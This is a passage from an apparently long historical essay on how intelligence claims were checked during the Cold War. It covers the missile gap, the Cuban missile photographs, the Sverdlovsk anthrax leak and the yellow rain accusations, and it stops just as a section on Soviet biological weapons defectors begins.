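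Khrushchev had his own reasons to support the claim. In a discussion transcribed in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali said Soviet records show that Khrushchev decided in late 1959 to cut conventional forces and spend more on consumer goods while better missiles were being developed. He knew that the Soviet Union was behind and feared that the United States would exploit this. Another historian, John Prados, added that William Whalen, a Soviet spy on the staff of the American Joint Chiefs, had access to the national intelligence estimates. Khrushchev may therefore have known how well the bluff was working.

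Senator John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1958 Senate campaign and his 1960 presidential campaign. He claimed that the country was "losing the satellite missile race" through complacency and penny-pinching. He was more careful on another occasion, when he said that he wanted to avoid disputes over dates and numbers and that the country, if it had to err, should err on the side of security. That rule is sensible when the uncertainty is small, but it gave voters no way to tell when a warning was too exaggerated to act on. As president, Kennedy joked on a secret White House recording that he had helped spread the "myth".

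### Film, a defector in place and a new estimate

The evidence that settled the question arrived over about thirteen months. In August 1960 a satellite from Corona, a secret American reconnaissance programme, returned 20 pounds of film to earth. Bird and Bird write that this mission produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's and gave no direct evidence of ICBM deployment. A mission launched on 10 December photographed an ICBM site for the first time, and the task force wrote its first satellite-based report on whether the installation at Plesetsk was one.

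Meanwhile the assumption behind the forecasts was weakening. In October 1960 a new type of missile exploded at Tyuratam and killed many people, including the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Moscow Radio attributed his death to an air crash. American analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into the area and slowly worked out what had happened. Test launches in February and March 1961 confirmed that the Soviet Union had a second ICBM, the SS-7, which used fuel that could be stored in the missile and needed far less ground equipment than the SS-6. The coming of the SS-7 gave Soviet leaders good reason not to build hundreds of SS-6s, however often they tested them.

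In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, met American and British officers in person for the first time. A CIA report of 16 May records him calling the missile gap a hoax. Penkovsky said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a tremendous missile force when the force was practically nonexistent. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. He was a single source, partly repeating what senior generals had told him about their own programme. But his account undercut the impression Khrushchev was trying to create, so Moscow was less likely to have planted it.

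His report did not settle the argument. In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, approved in June 1961, the agencies lowered their figure for mid-1961 to 50–100 launchers. The State Department preferred 75–125, the Air Force at least 120, and the Army and Navy only "a few". The agencies wrote that the 50–100 range depended largely on a judgment about "what we have detected and what we are likely to have missed". They still could not tell whether they had found so little because their coverage was poor or because there was little to find.

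Satellite photographs from June and July resolved most of this doubt. Interpreters identified two ICBM complexes under construction or complete, and saw that sites in the field closely resembled installations at the test range. Now that they knew what to look for, they checked previously suspected sites and found that many contained no ICBMs. In early September the Hyland panel met again and concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 operational launch pads.

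On 21 September 1961 the agencies issued a new estimate, which the Office of the Historian has published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They put the Soviet ICBM force at 10 to 25 launchers and expected little growth in the following months. They judged they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. The high end of the range allowed for complexes in the remaining areas, and two of the five confirmed or possible complexes were in places nobody had suspected.

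The photographs also showed that satellites could find missiles where they existed. In the western Soviet Union, interpreters had identified about 50 sites with about 200 pads for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. This supported the agencies' earlier estimate of 250 to 300 such launchers nationwide. The claim of a large medium-range force was therefore right, although the claim of a large ICBM force had been badly inflated.

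Even the new low figure was too high, since later analysis found only four ICBM launchers for mid-1961. But the agencies correctly forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, when the actual number was 91. The Air Force dissented again, claiming about 50 launchers for mid-1961 and forecasting about 250 for mid-1963.

The public first learned of the correction through a leak. On 25 September Joseph Alsop wrote in the *Washington Post* that the maximum number of Soviet ICBMs was now "well under 50". The administration still had to decide whether to confront Khrushchev, who was using his supposed missile strength to pressure the Western powers in Berlin. According to Weapons and Warfare, a history website, there was concern that exposing his weakness might seem threatening. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, told a business audience in Virginia that the United States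 could answer a Soviet surprise attack with at least equal force. He did not mention the satellites, so his listeners had to take the correction on trust, as they had the original warning.

### The opposite mistake

Satellites let analysts count existing launchers, but analysts still had to estimate how many more Soviet leaders would decide to build. The agencies' October 1963 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, put the number of operational Soviet ICBM launchers outside the test range at 105 to 120 and forecast 400 to 700 for mid-1969. The agencies saw no sign that Soviet leaders were trying to match the United States in numbers. They expected moderate growth, partly because missiles competed for money with civilian industry, space flight and missile defence.

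The Soviet Union instead built up its force much faster, and commonly cited counts put it at about 1,000 ICBM launchers by 1969. *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, an introduction to the declassified estimates by CIA historians, concludes that forecasts in the 1960s underestimated the number of launchers by about as much as earlier forecasts had overestimated it. The later error was far smaller relative to the size of the force. The introduction attributes it to a failure to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. Analysts could by then count launchers with some confidence, but they still had to guess Soviet intentions.

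## The Cuban missile photographs of 1962

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began shipping weapons and men to Cuba on an unprecedented scale, and American analysts again had to judge what Soviet leaders intended. On 19 September the intelligence agencies approved a special estimate, SNIE 85-3-62. *Telegram 78480 from McCone, September 19* (1962) gives its conclusions. Despite the State Department's title, the cable was evidently sent to John McCone, who had replaced Dulles as Director of Central Intelligence and was on his honeymoon in France. The agencies believed that the Soviet Union mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They acknowledged that missiles able to reach the United States would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but thought a submarine base was more likely. Either step, they wrote, would be "incompatible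 with Soviet practice to date", because it would involve far more risk than Soviet leaders had so far accepted.

The agencies rightly judged that missiles in Cuba might provoke the United States to act, but they wrongly assumed that Khrushchev saw the risk as they did. They also had some reason to distrust reports of missiles. Richard Lehman's internal review, *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (1962), quotes a July memorandum noting that U-2 flights had repeatedly disproved such reports. The first recognisable missile equipment did not reach the San Cristóbal area of western Cuba until 17 or 18 September.

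McCone had disagreed since August. According to *Memorandum prepared by McCone, October 31* (1962), he told senior officials on 10 August that the unidentified cargo might be electronic equipment for use against the American launch site at Cape Canaveral, or military equipment including medium-range missiles. On 29 August a U-2 photographed sites for anti-aircraft missiles of the type that had shot down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. McCone reasoned that the missiles were there to "blind our reconnaissance eye" while something more important arrived. Most officials saw nothing unusual, because Moscow had given the same weapon to other friendly states.

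McCone's conclusion was correct, but he had no direct evidence for it and his reasoning was partly wrong. Holland's *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (2005) cites a Soviet general's account that the anti-aircraft missiles were there to stop an air attack, not reconnaissance. McCone had also damaged his credibility by suggesting that the United States fake a provocation at its Guantánamo base as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. It was reasonable for officials to discount his warning because they knew what he wanted, even though the warning proved correct.

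Meanwhile the government was limiting its own surveillance of Cuba. On 10 September Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, worried about losing another U-2, pressed the CIA to replace a long flight over Cuba with four more cautious ones, two of which would stay over international waters. Bad weather delayed the flights, and the area around San Cristóbal went unphotographed for 45 days. Yet on 17 September Rusk assured senators in a closed hearing that the government had "very firm information indeed" about missile sites. On 9 October the columnist Walter Lippmann, probably drawing on a private briefing, told his readers that little of military interest could happen in Cuba without American knowledge. These claims were meant to reassure, but they too rested on secret evidence and were inflated.

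### What Senator Keating knew

Kenneth Keating, a Republican senator from New York, said in *Soviet Activities in Cuba* (1962), a Senate speech on 31 August, that five sources had confirmed the landing of 1,200 Soviet troops at the port of Mariel. He added that about 1,000 foreigners in fatigues had been working "in all probability on or near a missile base". But he spent much of the speech warning that Soviet equipment in Cuba would interfere with rockets launched from Cape Canaveral, though he admitted he had no evidence of this.

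He was more specific on 10 October, saying in *Cuba* (1962) that six launching sites for intermediate-range missiles were under construction and that missiles could be operational within six months. He called his sources "100 percent reliable" but did not name them.

Keating was right that Soviet soldiers were arriving, although the CIA had told the president on 9 August that it did not believe the new arrivals included combat troops. His October claim was also right about the most important point, the missile sites. American photographs eventually showed six sites for medium-range missiles and three for longer-range missiles, so his count was close, though the first missiles were ready much sooner than he expected. The missile base he claimed in August was probably something else, since Lehman judged that no ballistic missile equipment had yet reached Cuba when the U-2 flew on 29 August.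 No evidence ever supported his fears about Cape Canaveral.

Nobody has established who Senator Keating's sources were. The Wilson Center's *Senator Keating's Source* makes a case for Karl von Spreti, the West German ambassador to Cuba. In 1970 an American television reporter, relying on an unnamed Bolivian official, claimed that von Spreti had taken his information to Keating after the CIA dismissed it. German records show that von Spreti met State Department officials in Washington on 3 October 1962. A West German intelligence report of 21 September, based on a source in Prague, stated that rocket bases in Cuba would be operational by the end of November.

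This makes von Spreti a plausible source for the October speech. But no document records him passing anything to Keating, and the Washington visit came a month too late to explain the August speech. Cuban refugees and officials unhappy with Kennedy's policy could also have supplied some of Keating's information.

Keating's later claims show that being right in October proved little about his sources. Time's *Cuba Building Up Again* reported that, after the missiles had left, he said he had "absolutely confirmed and undeniable evidence" that the Soviet Union was maintaining the sites, and suggested that missiles might remain in caves. Kennedy had Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and McCone answer him with an unusually detailed public report on Cuba's military strength, and no hidden missiles were ever found.

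### How analysts identified the missiles

A Cuban agent's report finally helped show where to take photographs. Dated 7 September and written in secret ink, it described "very secret and important work" in the mountains near San Cristóbal. Two refugees had separately described large missiles heading west from Havana. CIA officers marked out a suspicious area on a map, but feared that the White House would dismiss a CIA request for a flight as politically motivated, so they asked the Defense Intelligence Agency to make the request.

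On 14 October Major Richard Heyser flew a U-2 over western Cuba and took 928 photographs in six minutes. Interpreters received the film the next morning and by four in the afternoon were almost certain they had found large surface-to-surface missiles. The CIA memorandum of 16 October, which Alpha History's *Probable Soviet MRBM sites in Cuba* transcribes, lists 14 large tents, 15 smaller ones and 75 vehicles at the first site. Many kinds of army camp would fit that list, but the interpreters also saw long, canvas-covered objects on trailers, which they measured and compared with missiles the Soviet army had paraded in Moscow. The length matched that of the SS-4, a medium-range missile that could travel 1,020 nautical miles, far enough to hit Washington.

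Oleg Penkovsky, the Soviet colonel who had called the missile gap a hoax, had not warned that missiles were going to Cuba. But he had given the CIA and British intelligence secret technical documents on the SS-4 missile, which analysts handled under the code word IRONBARK. From these, they could work out which vehicles belonged to a launch site and how long a crew needed to prepare a missile. The CIA's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962), which carries that code word, reports eight launchers and sixteen missiles at two sites. Analysts judged that the missiles had to be considered already operational and that crews could launch them within 18 hours of a decision to launch.

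Penkovsky's documents therefore helped most in estimating how much time Kennedy had. The US government could not mention them in public without exposing him, so its public case had to rest on the photographs. The Soviet police arrested him on 22 October anyway.

### Showing the photographs

On 22 October, before Kennedy announced the discovery and a naval blockade of Cuba that evening, American envoys and CIA officers took the photographs to allied leaders. Sherman Kent (1972) describes these meetings in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*, including his own with the French president, Charles de Gaulle. De Gaulle told Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, that he needed no evidence, since Kennedy would not have sent a man of Acheson's eminence with misinformation. He then looked at the pictures through a reading glass. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, looked at them for only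 a few seconds and said that if Kennedy was convinced, that was "good enough for him."

Closer study of the photographs would not have helped allied leaders much. As Kent admits, a layman could recognise aircraft or the star-shaped layout of an anti-aircraft site, but had to take nearly everything about the long-range missile sites on faith. Viewers even had to take the briefers' word that the pictures showed Cuba. The leaders were mainly deciding whether to trust Kennedy and his photo interpreters.

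The Canadian prime minister, John Diefenbaker, was less sure that this would satisfy others. He wrote himself a note to ask how to present proof to the United Nations, then tore it up and threw it on the floor, where the CIA briefer collected the pieces. That evening he suggested in Parliament that a group of nations inspect the sites. The next day he insisted that he had not meant to doubt the American account.

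The British press was openly sceptical on the morning of 23 October. Some papers mentioned the approaching American elections and earlier intelligence failures. Chester Cooper, the CIA officer in London, obtained permission to show the photographs on television with the locations removed. He also gave copies to newspapers, since the pictures were going to be broadcast anyway, and told headquarters afterwards. Kent was in Paris preparing a briefing where French reporters could see selected pictures but not reproduce them. The next morning he found some of the photographs in the newspapers, and Washington agreed to release four. In another account, Kennedy decided to publish the photographs after speaking to the British ambassador on the evening of 23 October, but by then British television was already showing them.

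André Fontaine of *Le Monde* had written that American intelligence services sometimes made mistakes. Kent offered him a private briefing and warned him that neither of them was expert enough to identify the terrain as Cuban. Fontaine replied that he was prepared to believe it was Cuba because Castro himself had complained of American aircraft over the island. Fontaine was sensible to use an admission by the other side, but it confirmed only that the Americans had been photographing Cuba, not that the objects in the pictures were missiles.

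### Stevenson and Zorin

Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, had unknowingly presented false evidence about Cuba before the missile crisis. On 15 April 1961, two days before a CIA-organised force of exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, bombers attacked Cuban airfields. Another bomber landed in Miami, and its pilot claimed to be a defector from Castro's air force. Stevenson showed a committee of the General Assembly a photograph of a bomber and pointed out its Cuban markings, which the CIA had painted on as part of its cover story. Because his own government had deceived him, his word was weak evidence in October 1962, even for people who believed he was honest.

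The Security Council met on 25 October with the Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, in the chair. Zorin said that the United States had only false evidence from its intelligence agency. He asked why Kennedy, if he had known of the missiles since 16 October, had not mentioned them to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, when they met two days later. Stevenson asked Zorin for a yes or no on whether the Soviet Union was placing medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba. Zorin replied that he was not in an American courtroom. Stevenson said he would wait for an answer "until hell freezes over", and his staff set up enlarged photographs on easels. Zorin recalled the photograph of 1961 and said that nobody would believe a man who had lied once.

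The answer to his question about Gromyko was that Kennedy wanted to hide what he knew until he had chosen a response, though outsiders could not verify this. The 1961 photograph was a good reason to demand more than Stevenson's assurance, but it did not show that the new pictures were false. Stevenson invited the Soviet and Cuban governments to let United Nations inspectors visit the sites, which would have tested the claim directly. Their unwillingness counted somewhat against them, although Cuba feared an invasion and so had reason to keep foreigners away from its defences.

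The Soviet government confirmed Kennedy's central claim within a week. On 27 October Khrushchev publicly offered to remove the weapons from Cuba if the United States removed its missiles from Turkey. The next day Moscow Radio announced that he had ordered the weapons dismantled and shipped home. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw the missiles in Turkey. Castro refused to admit inspectors, so American aircraft and ships photographed the missiles on the decks of departing Soviet vessels. By contrast, the Iraqi government never confirmed the claims Colin Powell brought to the same Council in 2003.

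The admission also confirmed that Soviet officials had lied or been misinformed. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, recalled the Soviet ambassador in Washington assuring him in early September that Moscow would never place missiles in Cuba.

### What the photographs missed

American intelligence did much worse at counting soldiers. During the crisis, officials believed that about 10,000 Soviet military personnel were in Cuba. By early 1963, after many had left, they estimated 16,000 to 17,000. Soviet records that became available after the Cold War put the force at about 42,000. Many soldiers had crossed the Atlantic below deck and wore civilian clothes on the island.

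Analysts had warned that warheads for the long-range missiles were probably in Cuba, but they also failed to discover that the Soviet force had shorter-range nuclear weapons for fighting an invasion. Historians using Soviet sources count nearly 100 of these: about 80 warheads for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna battlefield rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. Interpreters spotted a Luna launcher in low-level photographs, but it could also fire conventional rockets. The nuclear cruise missiles closely resembled coastal-defence missiles, which the CIA had already identified in Cuba in September. Soviet submarines sent towards Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, which Heitchue (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, also lists among the things American intelligence missed.

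The secret evidence had therefore led officials to underestimate the danger of the response some of them favoured. Kennedy's military chiefs urged him to bomb the sites and then invade. They did not know that the defenders had battlefield nuclear weapons. Moscow had forbidden its commander to use them without permission, but he might have struggled to control every unit during an invasion. Former American officials learned about these weapons only in 1992, when a Soviet general described them at a conference in Havana.

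## The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak and yellow rain: two American accusations against the Soviet Union

In April and May 1979, an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States correctly blamed a leak from a secret military laboratory, which Moscow took thirteen years to admit. About eighteen months after making that charge, the United States also accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for attacks on villagers and guerrillas in Southeast Asia, in a substance known as yellow rain. Nobody has confirmed this second charge, and the yellow material turned out to be bee droppings. Supplying toxins for attacks would have violated the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. A leak would not in itself have violated the treaty, but it could have been a sign of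 a banned weapons programme.

### Rumours from a closed city

In October 1979 a Russian-language émigré newspaper in West Germany reported a germ accident in Sverdlovsk with thousands of deaths. The first American intelligence reports, collected in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), were cautious. The CIA heard of 40 to 60 deaths and treated a weapons accident as one possible explanation. Analysts then went back to satellite pictures and intercepted signals from that spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and of a visit by the Soviet defence minister. A CIA memorandum from about 1980 called the evidence for a weapons agent circumstantial but "compelling".

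By March 1980 Washington was accusing Moscow in public. The Soviet news agency TASS replied, under the headline "A Germ of Lying", that people had fallen ill from eating tainted meat.

Some of the American reasoning was wrong even though the conclusion was right. The CIA memorandum argued that the authorities had relied almost entirely on soldiers to deal with the outbreak, and another report claimed that they had barred civilian doctors from treating victims. Later interviews showed that city hospitals treated the patients and that soldiers did little or none of the public health work. An Air Force summary from about September 1980 estimated 200 to 2,000 deaths, three to thirty times the number since documented.

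The Americans also had a much better clue, recorded in a top-secret report of 3 March 1980. Many victims worked at a ceramics factory near the military site, which tainted meat could hardly explain unless the factory canteen had served it. Most outside scientists never saw the report.

### Why the meat story seemed plausible

Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals, and it had been present around Sverdlovsk since before the 1917 revolution. Sheep and cattle south of the city died of it that spring. Officials put up posters warning against uninspected meat and burned it at checkpoints, as an honest government would have done if meat had been the cause.

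The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review its evidence. He was sceptical because most of the reports came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Doctors also believed then, from very few cases, that people who inhale anthrax fall ill within days, but the outbreak had lasted for weeks. American analysts explained the later deaths by supposing that the leak had also infected cattle and that people had eaten the meat, so part of their theory closely resembled the Soviet government's account of the outbreak.

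In April 1988 Soviet physicians presented their account at meetings in the United States. They reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, with 64 deaths. Meselson called the explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. The next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it, although he wanted a thorough investigation. The CIA's report on the visit, subtitled "The Deception Continues", criticised, among other things, the Soviet claim that most victims were men because the head of a household got the largest portion of meat. The CIA was right about the cause, but the Soviet doctors' death toll was far more accurate than the American estimates.

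### Mapping the victims

Independent scientists could visit the city only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Meselson took a team there in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) explains that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the team had to reconstruct the cases from other sources. They had a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate families, notes from 42 autopsies, and the names on graves in a cemetery section set aside for anthrax victims. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their relatives. These sources largely agreed. The final table lists 77 patients, of whom 66 died.

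A batch of bad meat would sicken people wherever they ate it, while a leak would sicken people who were downwind on a particular day. The team therefore plotted where patients had probably been during the daytime in the first week of April. Of the 66 patients whose home and workplace they knew, 57 fell within a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. The team also counted three patients who lived in the strip but worked elsewhere, which slightly favoured the leak theory, but the pattern was obvious without them.

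Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip helped to date the release. They had attended classes for military reservists at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the men went home each evening. The first known patient fell ill on 4 April. Records from an airport 10 kilometres away showed that between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from early morning until evening. During the rest of April it came from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of observations. Livestock also died of anthrax in six villages up to 50 kilometres away, all on the same line.

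The autopsies supported the map. In *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (1993), Meselson reported findings that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Old animal experiments showed that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause illness, so a single release could account for the whole outbreak without any tainted meat. Meselson and colleagues could not explain why no patient was younger than 24.

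They also could not say what Compound 19 had been doing. They thought the release could have been very small, so the site might have been doing defensive research, which the treaty allows. American weapons experts insisted that the release must have been much larger. Former participants in the Soviet programme later described Compound 19 as a production site, which supports the American view.

### Yeltsin's admission and the genetic evidence

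Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992 he told President George Bush privately that an accident at a military site had caused the outbreak. In May he told a newspaper that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". His position gave these statements some weight, but he was repeating what others had told him and he released no documents. The chairman of his own disarmament committee soon expressed doubts. The visits his government allowed were more useful because they produced evidence that did not depend on his word.

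The Russian defence ministry kept denying the leak. In a 1998 interview that Wampler and Blanton reproduce, General Valentin Yevstigneyev said that nobody on the base had fallen ill, although people 50 kilometres away had. But the compensation list included five residents of Compound 19, and villagers 50 kilometres away reported dead sheep but no human cases. He also said foreign experts had found four strains of anthrax, which he thought ruled out a single release. However, a laboratory might keep several strains, and meat from a few local animals would not be an obvious source of four.

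In 2016 researchers published a genome of the bacterium recovered from autopsy specimens (Medical Xpress, 2016). It resembled natural Russian strains and showed no sign of genetic engineering. That doesn't settle the cause, because an unmodified strain could have come from a sheep or from a military laboratory that had collected it from nature. The case for a leak still depends mainly on the map, the wind and the autopsies.

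### One leaf sample from Cambodia

On 13 September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had "physical evidence" of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. Most of the alleged victims were Hmong, a people from the mountains of Laos. The CIA had recruited many of them to fight the communists, and some went on fighting after the Americans left in 1975. Other alleged victims were Khmer Rouge soldiers resisting the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. Hmong refugees in Thailand described aircraft releasing a yellow liquid that fell like rain and left people vomiting blood. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) puts the alleged toll in Laos alone at 260 attacks and at least 6,500 deaths by the end of 1981. Haig said that tests had found high levels of three mycotoxins (poisons made by moulds) and that these did not occur naturally in the region.

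The physical evidence was one unrepeated test of one sample. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) traced the sample's history in *Yellow Rain*. They were leading critics of the charge, but they used the government's own declassified documents. In March 1981 a Thai officer gave the American embassy some vegetation from a part of Cambodia where Khmer Rouge soldiers had fallen ill. The soldiers had seen no aircraft spraying or gas shells. An embassy doctor who examined patients blamed malaria or other natural diseases, and possibly battle fatigue. A note sent with the sample recorded that mould was growing on it, which suggested a natural source for any mould toxin.

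A laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported that the sample contained the toxins. Sharon Watson, the Army intelligence analyst who had suspected them, sent the result to other agencies in a secret message on 17 August. Two weeks later the office of Richard Burt, a senior State Department official, asked for a version to publish. Watson and her colleagues thought publication was "ill-advised" because nobody had confirmed the test, but Burt overruled her, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). He then advised Haig to keep the result from the press temporarily, to secure "the maximum impact from this issue".

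### The laboratories that found nothing

The Minnesota laboratory later reported toxins in four more environmental samples and in blood, urine or tissue from about 20 people. A laboratory at Rutgers University found toxins in a yellow powder that ABC News had obtained. Government laboratories could not repeat these results. Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, count 251 samples tested by the US Army, about 70 by the British defence laboratory at Porton Down and about 50 by a Swedish laboratory, all negative. A French defence laboratory also found none.

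The most useful comparison involved a powder from Laos in which Minnesota had reported its highest toxin levels. The Army and Porton Down each tested part of the same sample, using methods that should have detected far smaller amounts, and neither found any.

Contamination may explain the difference. The Minnesota laboratory had worked for years with much larger quantities of the same toxins, and traces on its equipment could have produced false positives. An internal Army intelligence report of April 1987 found that the laboratory had reported toxins in 24 of 146 supposedly unexposed controls. The rate among alleged victims was higher, at nearly 40 percent of about 80 samples in a 1983 paper, which could suggest attacks. But the laboratory never adequately reported how it had tested its controls, and Army experiments on monkeys suggested that any traces in the refugees' bodies would have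 disappeared long before they reached Thailand. The internal report concluded that the blood and urine results could not be used as evidence of toxin attacks.

Secrecy made some of the negative results look like support. In 1982 the British government said it believed that chemical weapons, probably including mycotoxins, had been used. It did not disclose Porton Down's negative findings until 1986. Meanwhile, internal American documents and press reports claimed that Britain was withholding confirmation to avoid upsetting Moscow.

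### Bee droppings

The toxins, where anyone found them, made up only a tiny fraction of the yellow material. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down looked at a sample under an ordinary microscope and saw that it was almost entirely pollen. American laboratories had had such samples since 1979 but had not identified their main ingredient. Scientists in several countries eventually examined at least 100 samples, and every one consisted mainly of pollen.

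American officials replied that the Soviet Union had added the pollen deliberately, and Watson called it a "clever mixture". But Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots contained the same mixture, even on a single leaf. A product made in a Soviet factory should have been more uniform. The grains were also hollow, as pollen is after bees digest it. Thomas Seeley, a bee expert at Yale, recognised bee droppings from the description.

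It was still unclear whether bees could produce anything like rain. In March 1984, Seeley, Meselson and a Thai colleague watched many wild bees in Thailand leave their nests and cover an acre or more with yellow spots in a few minutes. The bees flew too high for people to see them easily. A similar shower fell on a team from the State and Defense Departments the next month. Chinese villagers had reported "yellow rain" in 1976 and feared it was poison dropped from aircraft, until university scientists traced it to bees.

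### The refugee interviews

The bees explained the spots but not the reported deaths. The main evidence for the deaths was testimony, which American investigators had collected badly. In 1979 an Army team let its Hmong interpreters select refugees who said they had witnessed attacks, which left out people who might have contradicted their accounts. One of the team's first questions was how the person's health had been before "this incident". Nearly all the accounts from Laos came from two camps run by former officers of the Hmong army. Refugees who hoped for asylum in the West also had a reason to tell Americans what they seemed to want to hear.

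The joint State-Defense team began work in Thailand in November 1983 and re-interviewed some of the witnesses. A man who had claimed to see an attack and six deaths now said that others had told him about it. An earlier interviewer had recorded a woman's description of an attack, but she now denied that it had happened. A resistance leader who had lived eight years on Phu Bia, the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly occurred, said he had seen none. The team also investigated 36 new reports of attacks between December 1983 and June 1984, and found no medical confirmation of any.

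Haig told Congress in a 1982 report that intelligence showed military activity at the time and place of every reported lethal attack, which seemed to corroborate the refugees' accounts independently. But when the team interviewed three families from neighbouring houses, the families could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months. Earlier interviewers had probably pressed refugees for exact dates, and in an area under frequent bombardment, many dates would have matched some military activity.

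The Hmong's suffering was real. The Laotian and Vietnamese armies were attacking them, and many were ill, wounded or bereaved. When investigators showed them leaves spotted with bee droppings, some sincerely identified the spots as poison.

### What defenders still argue

Defenders of the charge, whose arguments Tucker sets out, note that most of the samples the government laboratories tested were different from those that had tested positive. Many had been stored for months, and a Navy researcher found that the toxins could disappear from leaves within a week. Critics answer that no experiment has shown such a loss under the storage conditions used. Decay also does not easily explain the negative tests on the shared powder from Laos.

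The broader argument for the charge is harder to dismiss. Bees live throughout the region, but the reports came from places where Soviet-backed forces were fighting rebels. Witnesses in Laos and Cambodia described poisoned animals and plants as well as people, and defectors reported Soviet help with chemical weapons. Disproving the toxin claim would not rule out some other chemical, perhaps a strong riot-control agent. Katz and Singer (2016), in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, reanalysed declassified evidence and found strong support for the use of chemical or biological weapons, though not enough for a definitive judgment.

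War can explain part of this pattern, because it left people sick and injured, gave them reason to fear aircraft and brought investigators who asked for samples. Nobody recovered a contaminated shell or bomb from the battlefields, or documented a patient whose illness clearly came from a chemical weapon other than a riot-control agent. Haig's specific claim was therefore inflated, but whether someone used another chemical remains unresolved.

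The US government had still not withdrawn the charge when Meselson and Robinson reviewed it in 2008, although it had apparently dropped a related accusation about Afghanistan. Robert Gates called the CIA's claim about Afghanistan "false" at his 1991 confirmation hearing for director. In 1994 three Army scientists described the yellow rain inquiry as "a prime example of how not to conduct an investigation". Watson and two other analysts from the inquiry still stood by their conclusion in 2001.

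### Sampling, replication and access

Both accusations concerned places that outsiders could not visit. Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners, and Laos and Vietnam refused to admit a United Nations team investigating yellow rain. The lack of access delayed the Sverdlovsk inquiry more than the yellow rain inquiry. Meselson's team obtained the wind records for Sverdlovsk from an American archive, but they were of little use without the victims' addresses. The United States already had samples of the yellow spots, and a microscope could have shown at once that they were mostly pollen.

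How investigators chose their evidence also mattered. Meselson's team tried to include everyone who had died, so the map could have shown cases scattered across the city and refuted the leak theory. The early yellow rain interviewers mostly spoke to people who already said they had witnessed attacks. Refugees collected most of the samples, and no one recorded how they were handled, so even hundreds of samples could not make the evidence reliable.

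Investigators could check the evidence in both cases. At Sverdlovsk, the graves, autopsies and compensation list provided partly separate checks on who had died, and the wind records came from people who had no part in the dispute. In the yellow rain case, repeat tests contradicted the original finding, but only after Haig had announced it. The United States made the same mistake of relying on an unconfirmed finding in August 1998, when it bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it accused of making a nerve-agent ingredient. Tucker notes that the public evidence was a single soil sample that no neutral laboratory had confirmed.

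The weak yellow rain accusation also damaged the sound one about Sverdlovsk. Wampler and Blanton suggest that its failure probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk, since the same intelligence agencies backed both accusations. His distrust was reasonable, but it led him to give the Soviet account too much credit until he could examine the evidence in the city himself.

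## The defectors who described the Soviet biological weapons programme

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a secret Soviet biological weapons programme far larger than the one laboratory behind the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Kanatjan Alibekov, a more senior official who later took the name Ken Alibek, defected to the United States in 1992 and supported much of Pasechnik's account. Later evidence confirmed their central claim and showed that Western governments had underestimated the programme. But Alibek also made claims that nobody has been able to check, and some that look doubtful.

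### A civilian cover

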